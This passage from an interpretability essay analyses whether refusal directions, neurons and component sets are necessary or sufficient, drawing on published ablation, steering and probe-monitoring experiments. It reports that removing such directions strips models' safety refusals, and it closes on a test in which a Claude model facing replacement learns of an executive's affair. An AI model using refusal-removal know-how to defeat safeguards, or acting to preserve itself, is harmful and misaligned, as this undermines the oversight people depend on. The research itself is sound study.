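| A works, and B would replace it | continues | stops | continues | stops |
| A and B both work, either suffices | continues | continues | continues | stops |
| B works, and A is idle | continues | continues | stops | stops |

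The first column alone would give A a PN of 0 in every row. That is the right answer for a developer who wants to know whether an attacker could stop refusals by removing A, but a developer who wants to monitor the component that normally produces refusals needs the other columns.

Finding which components to hold fixed is hard when there are many, because twenty other components give more than a million possible sets. The result is also yes or no, although Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded version in 2004. They defined a component's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that component. If two components were both active and each was enough to produce the outcome, each would have a responsibility of 1/2.

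### Combining actual causation with PN and PS

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a score called probabilistic causal impact (PCI). Its main example is a bank that discriminates against women. In the simplest version, the bank checks men's credit but rejects women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her gender would not have helped, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her for that. Improving only her credit would not have helped either, because the bank never looked at it.

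Actual causation resolves this by holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. If she had been a man and still had not failed a check, she would have received the loan, so her gender is a cause. No fact the investigator could hold fixed would make her credit a cause.

In the version with chance, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it does not check. Men who pass the check always get the loan, and so do 5% of men who fail. Women who pass get it 90% of the time, and women who fail never do. Bob, a man with bad credit, is also rejected.

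Urbaniak and colleagues set seven requirements for any responsibility score. Four require gender and credit to each score above zero for both Alice and Bob. The other three require gender to score higher than credit for Alice, credit to score higher than gender for Bob, and gender to score higher for Alice than for Bob.

PNS fails the requirement that Alice's gender score higher than her credit. She would have had a 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of a loan as a woman with good credit, and a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance as a man with bad credit. Because she had no chance as she was, these are also the PNS values, so her credit scores higher than her gender. Changing her gender usually triggers a credit check that did not happen in reality, much as removing a component can trigger its backup.

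PNS also gives Bob's gender a score of zero, which breaks another requirement. We find this objection to PNS less persuasive, because a woman with Bob's credit could never get a loan from this bank. The requirement reflects the view that being male contributed to Bob's rejection by leading to the check.

PCI is an average over many simulated cases:

1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check this applicant as a woman and as a man.
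2. Choose at random which suspected causes to change, and which other variables, called witnesses, to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model with the suspected causes at their actual values, then with different values, using the same chance events and witnesses.
4. Count the case if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not.

A cause's score is the number of cases that count and in which the cause was changed, divided by the total number of cases. In the bank example, the only possible witness is whether the applicant failed a check, and the method holds this variable fixed half the time.

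| Suspected cause | PNS | PCI without a witness | PCI with the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gender | 0.045 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Alice's credit | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Bob's gender | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Bob's credit | 0.860 | 0.228 | 0.119 |

PCI with the witness meets all seven requirements. Without it, Alice's credit still comes first.

The published PCI values contain a calculation error. The method changes gender and credit in two-thirds of cases each, and the calculation multiplies by this fraction twice, but the framework's definition does so only once. Alice's scores with the witness should be 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit, which doesn't change their order.

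The scores also depend heavily on the investigator's choices. We calculate that 90% of the score for Alice's credit comes from cases that also changed her gender. Changing one variable at a time would make gender's lead much larger.

Sampling keeps the search feasible. Testing for actual causation means determining whether any set of witnesses reveals a dependence, which can require checking every set. PCI estimates how often a randomly chosen set reveals one. In the benchmark, exhaustive search reached its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables, while sampling continued to between 73 and 145. Urbaniak and colleagues report that at least 85% of sampling's attributions stayed correct up to a limit they give as about 60 variables in one passage and 89 in another. Sampling can miss a dependence that only a rare set of witnesses reveals, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation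 as exhaustive search.

The framework needs a complete causal model, which is available for a neural network at the level of its components. Suppose component A has a perfect backup, and a researcher changes only A and holds the backup inactive in half the runs. The behaviour stops in those runs, so A scores 0.5, although its probability of necessity (PN) is 0 when the backup is free to respond. The 0.5 comes entirely from how often the researcher held the backup inactive. For a known backup, it is clearer to report PN twice, once with the backup free to respond and once with it held inactive.

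PCI would be more useful when nobody knows where the backups are, but the number of components is then an obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which is about the largest number of variables in the benchmark, and one of the models Kadir and colleagues studied has 1,152. A researcher would have to shortlist components first and could easily leave out a dormant backup.

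## Comparing the probabilities with ordinary patching scores

A researcher who ablates a component on 1,000 prompts and records the outcome for each one has already done most of the runs needed for PN. It is not yet clear whether PN, PS and PNS provide any information that the average effect doesn't.

### What the average effect already contains

Let *p* be the rate of the behaviour with the component, *q* the rate without it, and *h* the share of prompts that show the behaviour only without it. As shown earlier, PNS is the average effect plus *h*:

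PNS = (p − q) + h

Under monotonicity *h* is zero, and PNS is the average effect by another name. If there is also no confounding, the other two probabilities only rescale it:

PN = (p − q) / p

PS = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The first of these formulas is the necessity score of Barez and colleagues, described at the start. Under these assumptions, readers can calculate all three probabilities from any paper that reports *p* and *q*.

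The assumption about confounding can matter much more than *h*. In the red-team example, *h* was only 0.004. Forcing the feature on for every prompt gave a refusal rate of 0.799, and forcing it off gave 0.078. Rescaling this average effect gave a PN of 0.90 and a PS of 0.78, but the paired runs gave 0.95 and 0.30. The rescaled PS is too high because the feature is already active on most of the prompts where it can cause a refusal, which leaves few such prompts among the inactive ones. A developer who trusted it would expect forcing the feature on to turn 156 of the 200 inactive, answered prompts into refusals, but it turns only 60.

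### Prompts that respond in opposite directions

As with the Llama model earlier, *h* can't exceed *q* or 1 − *p*, and in published refusal experiments this often restricts it to a narrow range. The table gives these limits for all three models in the same neuron-ablation study, counting the component as present in every intact run.

| Model | Refusals per 100 prompts | Average effect (points) | PNS (points) | PN |
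|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen model | 87 → 2 | 85 | 85–87 | 0.98–1 |
| Llama | 90 → 34 | 56 | 56–66 | 0.62–0.73 |
| Second Qwen model | 90 → 58 | 32 | 32–42 | 0.36–0.47 |

PNS can add at most 10 points here, because the intact models refused nearly everything. It could add more when a model refuses about half of the prompts, as it might on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

Changes in opposite directions do occur in practice. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, asked three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, whether one object was left of, above or in front of another. For comparison, they ran two older methods that adjust how the model spreads its attention over the image. On photographs of objects in front of or behind each other, Gemma 3's F1 score,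 which is lower when a model neglects one of the two answers, rose by 8.4 points while its accuracy fell by 0.2. The F1 score can't change unless some answers change, so the intervention must have made about as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct, and its average effect on accuracy was therefore close to zero.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency on the same questions

An experiment in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, from November 2026, comes close to measuring PNS inside a model. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B national flags and asked for each country's capital. As a control, they asked the same question with a plain grey image. They kept only the cases where the model was right with the flag and wrong with the grey image.

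The component was a set of directions associated with the country or the capital. To find them, the researchers estimated how a small change in an internal state affects the model's final scores, which gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. They then added directions one at a time, up to a limit of 15, 25 or 35, to rebuild the difference between the model's state for one country and its state for others. The set for Canada included directions for "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". For comparison, they built sets using only different forms of the name.

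Each question needed four runs:

| Rest of the model's state | Component from the flag run | Component from the grey run |
|---|---|---|
| From the flag run | Correct, by selection | If wrong, the component was necessary |
| From the grey run | If correct, the component was sufficient | Wrong, by selection |

When the researchers swapped directions for the capital, all three larger sets restored nearly every answer. In the harder test, they swapped only the directions for the country, so the model still had to work out the capital. The set of 35 restored about 85% of the answers, but it was both necessary and sufficient for only 15% of the questions. Sets built from the country's name alone rarely disrupted or restored an answer.

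The researchers suggest that other components also supported the original answers, which would fit the backup behaviour described above. They repeated the test with 25 directions in nine models from three families. In every family, the larger models depended less on the country directions. Sufficiency rose with size in the Gemma and DeepSeek models but fell in the Qwen models. Ablation alone would therefore have made the directions look less important in the larger Gemma and DeepSeek models, even though the directions became better at restoring the answer.

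PNS compares two states of a component while the rest of the case stays the same, so it compares the two cells in one row of the table. The 15% joint rate is not a PNS, because it takes one cell from each row and counts the questions where the component determines the answer against both backgrounds. PNS is the sufficiency rate for the grey inputs alone and the necessity rate for the flag inputs alone, in the latter case because the selection guarantees a correct answer in the other cell.

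With equal numbers of flag and grey inputs, the identity linking the three probabilities gives:

PNS = ½ × necessity rate + ½ × sufficiency rate

The necessity rate is at least 15%, the joint rate, because it includes every question counted there. It is at most 30%, because the only other questions it could include are the 15% on which the component failed the sufficiency test. PNS over the combined inputs is between 0.50 and 0.58, more than three times the joint rate. The experiment used at most 50 flags, so these percentages also have sizeable sampling errors, about 10 points either way for a rate of 15%.

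Ordinary patching would have shown most of this. With the flags, accuracy starts at 100%, so the average fall after the exchange is the necessity rate. With the grey images, it starts at zero, so the average rise is the sufficiency rate. Only the joint rate requires matching the results question by question, and the two averages already limit it. If they were 20% and 85%, the joint rate would be between 5% and 20%. The experiment gives a good reason to test in both directions, but researchers can do that without calculating PNS.

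### Three tests of sufficiency

Stöhr and colleagues found apparently the opposite, that a few attention heads were necessary but no small set was sufficient. They used pairs of images showing the same objects with their positions swapped. They patched each head's output from one image's run into the other's, and ranked the heads by how much of the margin between the two answers each restored. Then they ablated the highest-ranked heads together. In Ministral 3, removing 7 of the 832 heads in the language part of the model left less than 10% of the original margin. The median number needed for a similar drop was one head in Gemma 3 and 12 in InternVL3.5.

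To test sufficiency, Stöhr and colleagues kept the highest-ranked heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages. The three models retained more than half the margin only when 71% to 100% of the heads were kept. They conclude that the computation is spread across the model, although it depends heavily on a few heads.

PS sets a much easier test, which is whether switching a component on would produce the behaviour while the rest of the model keeps working. The patching scores that Stöhr and colleagues used for their ranking are closer to this test. The highest score in Gemma was 1.0, meaning that a single head restored the whole margin. A head can pass this test and still have no effect when the other heads are disabled. Researchers who report that a component is "sufficient" should therefore say whether they switched it on in an ordinary run, restored it in a corrupted run,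 or disabled everything else.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use a milder version of the third test. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that often matter on the same prompts. For each group and prompt, they chose some of the layers that the group spans and made three checks:

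1. Removing the group from those layers must change the model's next-word probabilities substantially.
2. Removing the other neurons in those layers must leave the probabilities nearly unchanged, apart from a few neurons that matter on most kinds of text and always stay on.
3. Removing the group and the other neurons together must change the probabilities substantially, which shows that the chosen layers matter at all.

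At least one group passed all three on 10.3% of about 10 million new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When the same group had to pass in at least 12 layers, the share fell to 3.3%. Unlike the flag experiment, this one makes every change on the same prompt. It still doesn't measure PNS, because "sufficient" here means the group works without its neighbours. The percentages also depend on the researchers' cut-offs for "substantially" and "nearly unchanged".

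One of the groups has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Keeping only those six neurons and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, preserved most predictions. Even then, removing any one of the six had almost no effect. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron was enough to ruin the prediction. A paper should therefore report PN for a group separately from PN for its members.

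### Damage to other behaviours

A component can be necessary for refusal simply because everything the model does depends on it. Li and Subramani measured how common this is for circuits, the sets of components that researchers consider responsible for a task. They studied six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit included every component that was in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

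They then measured how much of each example's set the circuit covered, which they call consistency. To measure specificity, they compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives their results for two ways of scoring components, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts in the circuit | Scoring method | Share of an example's set that the circuit covers (median) | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own (points) |
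|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits made of heads and blocks were stable but barely specific to their tasks. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. Even removing components that belonged to only one of two circuits usually hurt other tasks about as much as their own. The exception was addition, where removing these components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

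Neither PN nor PNS can reveal this problem, because each is calculated for a single behaviour. If a model can't produce sensible text without a certain block, that block could have a PN near 1 for refusal, arithmetic and grammar. Researchers can check for this by also calculating PN for several unrelated behaviours and reporting the values side by side. They can do the same with the average effects from ordinary patching, so neither approach has an advantage here.

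The neuron circuits have the opposite weakness. Intervening on them does far more damage to their own task, but different examples of the task rely on different neurons. A neuron that is essential on 4% of prompts and irrelevant on the rest has an average effect and a PNS of only 0.04. PN can be much more informative if the neuron is active mainly on the prompts where it is essential. For example, if it is active on 5% of prompts, including that 4%, and all of them show the behaviour, its PN is 0.8. This is perhaps the clearest case where the conclusion depends on which prompts are counted.

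Li and Subramani caution that their results apply less directly to methods that alter a direction in the activations, as most refusal experiments do. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Claims that are stronger than their evidence

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims, and about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, which is a reason to report necessity explicitly. Each claim received two labels on Pearl's three levels, one for what the method can establish and one for the claim as worded. The wording was one level too high in 76 claims, typically because researchers had described a patching result with a word like "encodes" or called a set of components "the circuit". It was two levels too high in another 23, as when researchers inferred from a correlation that a model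 "represents" something. The rate of these mismatches was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain them. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. AI models did most of the labelling, but people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for errors about where in the paper a claim appeared.

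Joshi and colleagues class a necessity test as counterfactual evidence, the highest level. A PN from paired runs would therefore support the claim that certain refusals depended on a feature. It would not support the phrase "the circuit", which implies that no other set of components could do the same job, or the word "encodes", which is a claim about what the feature means. The published totals don't show how many of the 76 claims are about necessity, so it is hard to say how many PN would correct.

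### The case for continuous scores

The strongest practical argument for ordinary patching scores is that they can detect contributions too small to change an answer. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, use a typical pair of scores. They gave language models logic puzzles made of facts and rules, and prepared an altered version of each puzzle that called for a different next step. Their sufficiency score patches components from the original run into the altered run and measures how much of the margin returns:

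Sufficiency = (patched margin − altered margin) / (original margin − altered margin)

Their necessity score uses the same formula but patches in the other direction, so a low score means the components were needed. The yes-or-no rates from the flag experiment are coarser versions of these scores. If each margin could only be 1 for the original answer or 0 for the other, the average sufficiency score would equal the sufficiency rate, and one minus the average necessity score would equal the necessity rate.

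The coarser versions would have been useless for finding the heads that Stöhr and colleagues identified in Ministral and InternVL. The best single head restored 32% of the margin in Ministral and 26% in InternVL. If the margins in the two runs are equal and opposite, a patch has to restore more than half the difference to change the answer, so on a typical pair of images every head would get a yes-or-no score of 0.

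A continuous average also has a limitation, because it doesn't show how many answers change. Suppose a set of heads restores 60% of the margin on average. It might restore 60% on every prompt, which would change every answer if the margins are equal and opposite. Or it might restore the full margin on 60% of prompts and nothing on the rest, which would change only 60% of the answers. We would therefore use the continuous score to search for components, and PN and PS to report how those components affect the model's behaviour.

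### Judging a measure by its use

A more basic objection is that researchers should judge any measure by what it lets them do. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view, known as pragmatic interpretability, to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed choosing measurable tasks where success would mean progress toward a larger goal. On this view, PNS is worth using only if it helps researchers choose better components to steer, monitor or remove.

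Ordinary scores already pass tests of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues selected about 3% of attention heads for each of three decisions in a puzzle. On newly generated puzzles, these heads restored nearly all of the margin for choosing a premise or a rule, and roughly 60–85% for deciding when to stop adding premises. The pattern was the same in three prompt formats. The researchers then set a similar number of the highest-scoring heads to zero and measured accuracy on two established logic benchmarks. The accuracy of one model, phi-4, fell to 35% and 41%, close to chance, while zeroing random heads had little effect. General knowledge suffered less, though still noticeably. The researchers acknowledge that some of the damage may come from using zero as the replacement value.

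Stöhr and colleagues also amplified the position signal in the heads they had identified as necessary, by adding a multiple of each head's deviation from its average along one direction. Average accuracy on the spatial questions rose by 1.4 points in InternVL, 6.5 in Ministral and 7.9 in Gemma. Amplifying the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. The changes again varied widely between sets of prompts, and in Ministral they ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 21.3.

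Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers that were built on sparse-autoencoder features and stopped working when the data changed. This is fair, but it applies equally to PN and PNS, which are also specific to one set of prompts and one intervention.

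A direct comparison would be easy to design. Researchers could score a few hundred components on one set of prompts by average effect, continuous margin, PN, PS and PNS. They would then alter the same components in a different way on new prompts, for example by steering instead of ablating them, and check which score best predicted the changes in behaviour. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Stöhr and colleagues calculated PNS, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have predicted better.

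If *h* is zero for every component, PNS and the average effect rank the components identically and must predict equally well. PNS could do better only among components that produce the behaviour on some prompts and prevent it on others. PN and PS could do better in more cases, because they also depend on which prompts a component is naturally active on. The most useful test would therefore include features that are active on only some prompts, with separate predictions for which existing behaviours disappear and which new ones appear.

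## Applying the measure to refusal

Refusal experiments usually have two parts. Removing a component on harmful prompts that the model refuses gives an estimate of PN, and activating it on harmless prompts that the model answers gives an estimate of PS. The two parts use different prompts, so we don't combine the estimates into a PNS here.

### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction reduced refusals on 100 harmful prompts, and adding it produced refusals on 100 harmless ones. They concluded that the direction was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

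They also tested some of the models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark in which a classifier decides whether each reply is harmful. If we count every other reply as a refusal, we can calculate PN from the rates of harmful replies. The intact Llama-2 7B gave no harmful replies, so every harmful reply after the removal replaced a refusal, and PN equals the new rate, 0.23. For Llama-2 70B, PN is 0.04. Qwen 7B's rate of harmful replies rose from 7.0% to 79.2%, so its PN is between 0.78 and 0.85.

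These tests used each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Without it, the rate of harmful replies from the altered Llama-2 models rose to 79.9% and 62.9%. With the prompt, most of Llama-2's refusals did not depend on the direction alone, so calling it "necessary" was too strong.

*Minionese* (2026) describes two revisions from 2025 that complicate the earlier account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

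### Directions that are sufficient but rarely necessary

The eleven directions that Joad and colleagues found, one for each kind of refusal, differ far more in PN than in PS. When they steered Gemma 2 along seven of the directions, it refused all 100 benign test prompts, including the 50 that it answered without steering, so PS was 1. With the other four directions, it refused 93 to 97 of the prompts, including at least 43 of those 50, so PS was at least 0.86.

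Totals like these don't always narrow the range for PS so much. When Joad and colleagues steered Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests, it refused 47 of the 100 benign prompts, slightly fewer than before. Anywhere from 0 to 47 of those refusals could be new, so PS is between 0 and 0.94. Publishing the outcome for each prompt would let readers calculate PS exactly.

The high PS values also follow partly from how the researchers chose the steering strength. They looked for the smallest strength at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. At that strength, the model unsurprisingly refused most benign prompts too.

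Removal gave very different results. The table shows the share of initially refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after the researchers removed one direction.

| Kind of refusal the direction came from | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.018 |
| Help with crimes | 0.483 | 0.391 | 0.141 |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 0.735 | 0.329 | 0.040 |
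| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.009 | 0.145 | 0.031 |

In Gemma, the direction for unsafe requests has a PS of 1 and a PN of 0.018. Removing it leaves almost all of Gemma's refusals in place, so someone who only steered with it might wrongly conclude that it produces them.

The mixed direction described at the start seemed to do much better, but according to the paper's appendix, the 87.1% for Qwen came from another direction, built from a separately curated set of prompts. In the appendix, the mixed directions average only 35.0% over five random samples of prompts, ranging from 16.8% to 63.8%. The appendix also gives 0.918 instead of 0.735 for Qwen in the third row of the table. The PN of the mixed direction in Qwen is uncertain until these differences are resolved.

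PN also varies with the kind of request. In another test, Joad and colleagues removed a single safety-derived direction from Gemma and tried 47 previously refused prompts of each kind. (This was evidently not the direction in the first row of the table, because removing it eliminated most of the refusals.) Averaging their results gives a PN of 0.95 for the seven kinds that concern safety or content policy, and 0.58 for the four that concern missing information or abilities the model lacks. The claim that one direction controls refusal holds quite well for Gemma's safety refusals but not for its refusals in general.

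The same test checks monotonicity. In 517 trials on harmless prompts that Gemma had answered, removing the direction produced one new refusal, so PNS and the average effect are almost the same for this direction.

### Twelve of 14 refusals, and six of six harmless prompts

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports both parts of the experiment for a much smaller component, 50 of the 350,208 neurons of one type in Qwen3-4B. Disabling these neurons removed 12 of the model's 14 refusals. When the researchers copied the neurons' values from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless ones, the model refused all six. The table also includes a result for the corresponding neurons in a Llama model and 95% intervals that we calculated using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

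| Quantity | Model | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PN | Qwen3-4B | 12 of 14 | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| PS | Qwen3-4B | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.61–1 |
| PN | Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.19–0.68 |

The intervals are wide. Even with six refusals out of six, the true PS could be as low as 0.61.

They also cover only random sampling error. The 14 refusals came from the same 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues used to select the neurons, so the PN of 0.86 may be too high. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that a causal reading requires matched controls on data not used for selection. Liu and colleagues ran such a check on the refusal margin, but not on the count of lost refusals. Disabling the neurons reduced the margin by 64% on the original 16 prompts and by 57% on 200 new ones, while disabling 50 random neurons changed it by only 0.2%.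 The effect on the margin therefore seems to be real, though somewhat exaggerated on the prompts used for selection.

The PN and PS experiments also compare different states. The researchers removed refusals by setting the neurons' contribution to zero, but created them by replacing the neurons' natural values on harmless prompts, which need not be zero. A matching PN experiment would have replaced the neurons' values on harmful prompts with those from harmless ones.

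The definition of refusal matters much more than either of these problems. Liu and colleagues disabled the same neurons on 520 prompts from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and sorted the replies:

- 296 changed from a standard refusal to a warning, for example that the request was illegal and unethical.
- 96 changed from a refusal to something unclear, such as the opening of an article or story.
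- 3 changed from a refusal to compliance, and all three still contained disclaimers.

If the intact model refused nearly all 520 prompts, PN is about 0.76 when "refusal" means the standard wording and about 0.006 when it means withholding harmful help. Liu and colleagues count the 12 lost refusals as compliance. But a model that complies with 3 of 520 harmful requests is unlikely to comply with 12 of 14, so most of the 12 were probably warnings as well. The researchers conclude that the neurons control how the model refuses, not whether it does. The 0.86 is therefore best read as the PN of a style of refusal.

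Seven replies about suicide moved in the opposite direction, from "unclear" to "refusal", an apparent violation of monotonicity. In the published example, the original reply began "I am unable to provide" and the new one began "I cannot provide". Both decline the request, so at least in that example the apparent violation results from how the replies were labelled.

Disabling more neurons doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 neurons disabled, the Llama model lost all 12 of its refusals, but about half of its replies were degraded text. PN would be 1 if every lost refusal counted, but about half that if only coherent answers counted. In Gemma-2-9B, disabling neurons found by the same method had no effect on the refusal margin, however many the researchers disabled.

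### Probes that detect refusal without controlling it

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a behaviour from a model's activations, often by measuring how far they lie along one direction. Developers can use probes to monitor a model, and may assume a direction that predicts refusal also causes it.

In June 2026 an independent researcher posted a test of this assumption on an online forum. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in four families of models. The researcher used each direction to detect the behaviour and to steer it, then removed the direction. They report that every direction could steer the behaviour and detected it with a score of at least 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, but their table gives one Mistral direction a detection score of 0.49. Removing the directions was less successful. The table compares directions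 based on the difference between two averages with directions from a trained classifier.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of averages | Removing the classifier's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Mistral, refusal | Did not reduce it | Failed at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |

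Some of these directions again pass a test of sufficiency but fail one of necessity. The lower limit on PNS for Gemma is zero, because its refusal rate rose by 3 points without the direction. Unless that rise was sampling noise, at least 3% of prompts led to a refusal only without the direction, which violates monotonicity. PN could still be above zero, because other prompts may have led to a refusal only with the direction.

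The researcher attributes this to confounding. Suppose the harmful prompts used to build a probe are written more formally than the harmless ones. The difference between the two sets' average activations then points partly towards harm and partly towards formality. This direction detects harmful prompts well because both properties distinguish them, and adding enough of it can still push the model into refusing. But removing it may mostly remove information about formality and leave most of what the model uses to refuse. When the researcher corrected Gemma's direction for unrelated variation, removing it lowered refusal by 17 points. The original and corrected directions were nearly perpendicular in Mistral but almost the same in Llama 3, where the uncorrected direction had already worked.

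*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives independent evidence that probes can rely on surface cues. Its probes for malicious intent had a detection score of 1.0, which fell to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were missing. That is far below chance, so the probes usually rated harmless prompts as more malicious than the malicious ones. This supports the first half of the confounding account, but it doesn't show what removing the direction does to the model.

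The forum study is the work of one person and covers only two behaviours. The researcher fitted the rule for choosing between the original and corrected directions to the same 22 tests, and acknowledges that later layers may restore a signal after its removal, as in the Hydra experiments. Removal also counted as successful whenever the confidence interval for the change excluded zero, so even a small effect could count. If Gemma had refused every prompt beforehand, a fall of 17 points would mean a PN of only 0.17. We still recommend the removal test for any probe that developers want to use for control, because it takes few resources and caught failures that the other tests missed.

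### Sparse sets of components

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for whole attention and MLP blocks that write the refusal direction into the residual stream. In each of four models, they found a set of 28–48% of the blocks before a chosen layer. Removing the direction from only these blocks' outputs had 88–101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream itself.

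Siu and colleagues call each set "sufficient", meaning that intervening on it is enough to stop refusals. In Pearl's terms, this is evidence of a high probability of necessity (PN) for the set's contribution to the refusal direction. They did not test the probability of sufficiency (PS). The table gives the share of 512 new harmful prompts that led to harmful replies.

| Model | Blocks in the set | Direction removed from the set | Direction removed from all earlier components |
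|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 78.1% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 85.5% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 85.9% | 93.6% |

If the intact models gave no harmful replies, the third column is the PN of each set. If the intact Gemma had given harmful replies to 10% of the prompts, its set's PN would be between 0.76 and 0.87. Mistral's figure of 101% depends on the comparison. Its set had 92% of the effect of removal from all earlier components.

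These estimates are more reliable than the 12 of 14. Siu and colleagues chose the sets using 463 prompts that were not in the test, although they used the test prompts to choose the layer. They also checked for general damage. In Phi-4 Mini, removing the direction from every earlier component lowered the score on school mathematics by 28.1 points, compared with 1.4 points for removing it from the set. Damage to the model may therefore explain some of the refusals lost under full removal, but this is much less likely for the set.

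The results don't support calling any of these sets *the* refusal mechanism. When Siu and colleagues repeated the search and broke ties at random, they found somewhat different sets that worked about as well. Between 8 and 12 blocks appeared in every run, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some runs.

They also removed the direction from only the components outside each set. The rate of harmful replies was 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen. In Qwen, the rates for the set and for everything outside it add up to about 120%, so for roughly a fifth of the prompts, removing the direction from either group alone must have been enough to get a harmful reply. The PN values of different components can therefore add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the credit.

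Single blocks are harder to assess. Siu and colleagues compared removing the direction from every candidate block with removing it from all but one. Sparing any one block made almost no difference, so no single block was essential to the attack. Measuring a block's PN would require the opposite test, removing the direction from that block alone.

### Which refusal claims change

Claims based on steering alone weaken most. A direction can make a model refuse almost anything and still have a PN close to zero, so being able to induce refusals is poor evidence of what causes the model's existing ones. The original claim of necessity also weakens for Llama-2 with its default system prompt. The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B still affect the wording of refusals but appear much less important for safety.

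The probability of necessity (PN) strengthens narrower claims. One is that most of Gemma 2's safety refusals depend on one direction. Another is that most refusals in four models depend on what fewer than half of the earlier blocks add along that direction. But in both cases the average effect would have led to nearly the same conclusion. Most of the improvement came from testing what happens when the direction is removed as well as when it is activated, separating kinds of request, and reading the altered replies.

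Applying the measure has little effect on claims about the order of events inside a model. If recognising harm triggers the refusal feature, removing either one stops the refusal, so both can have a PN of 1 and PN can't show which comes first. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of one group of features on another and found that features for harmful content act upstream of features for refusal. Intervening on the harm features suppressed the refusal features at a rate of 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features.

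A high probability of necessity (PN) also doesn't rule out other ways of stopping the same refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a direction for a compliant persona that also suppresses refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. A developer who protected the refusal direction because of its high PN could therefore still lose refusals if the model's persona changed.

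## Applying the measure to deception and harmful capabilities

Developers can collect hundreds of refusals in an afternoon and can usually recognise them. Deception, blackmail and other misconduct are rarer in current models and harder to identify. Harmful capabilities raise a different problem because they vary by degree, while PN requires a yes-or-no outcome.

### Emotion features and blackmail

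Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on an early, unreleased version of the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who experience that emotion. They then used the model's activations as it read the stories back to find a direction for each emotion. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

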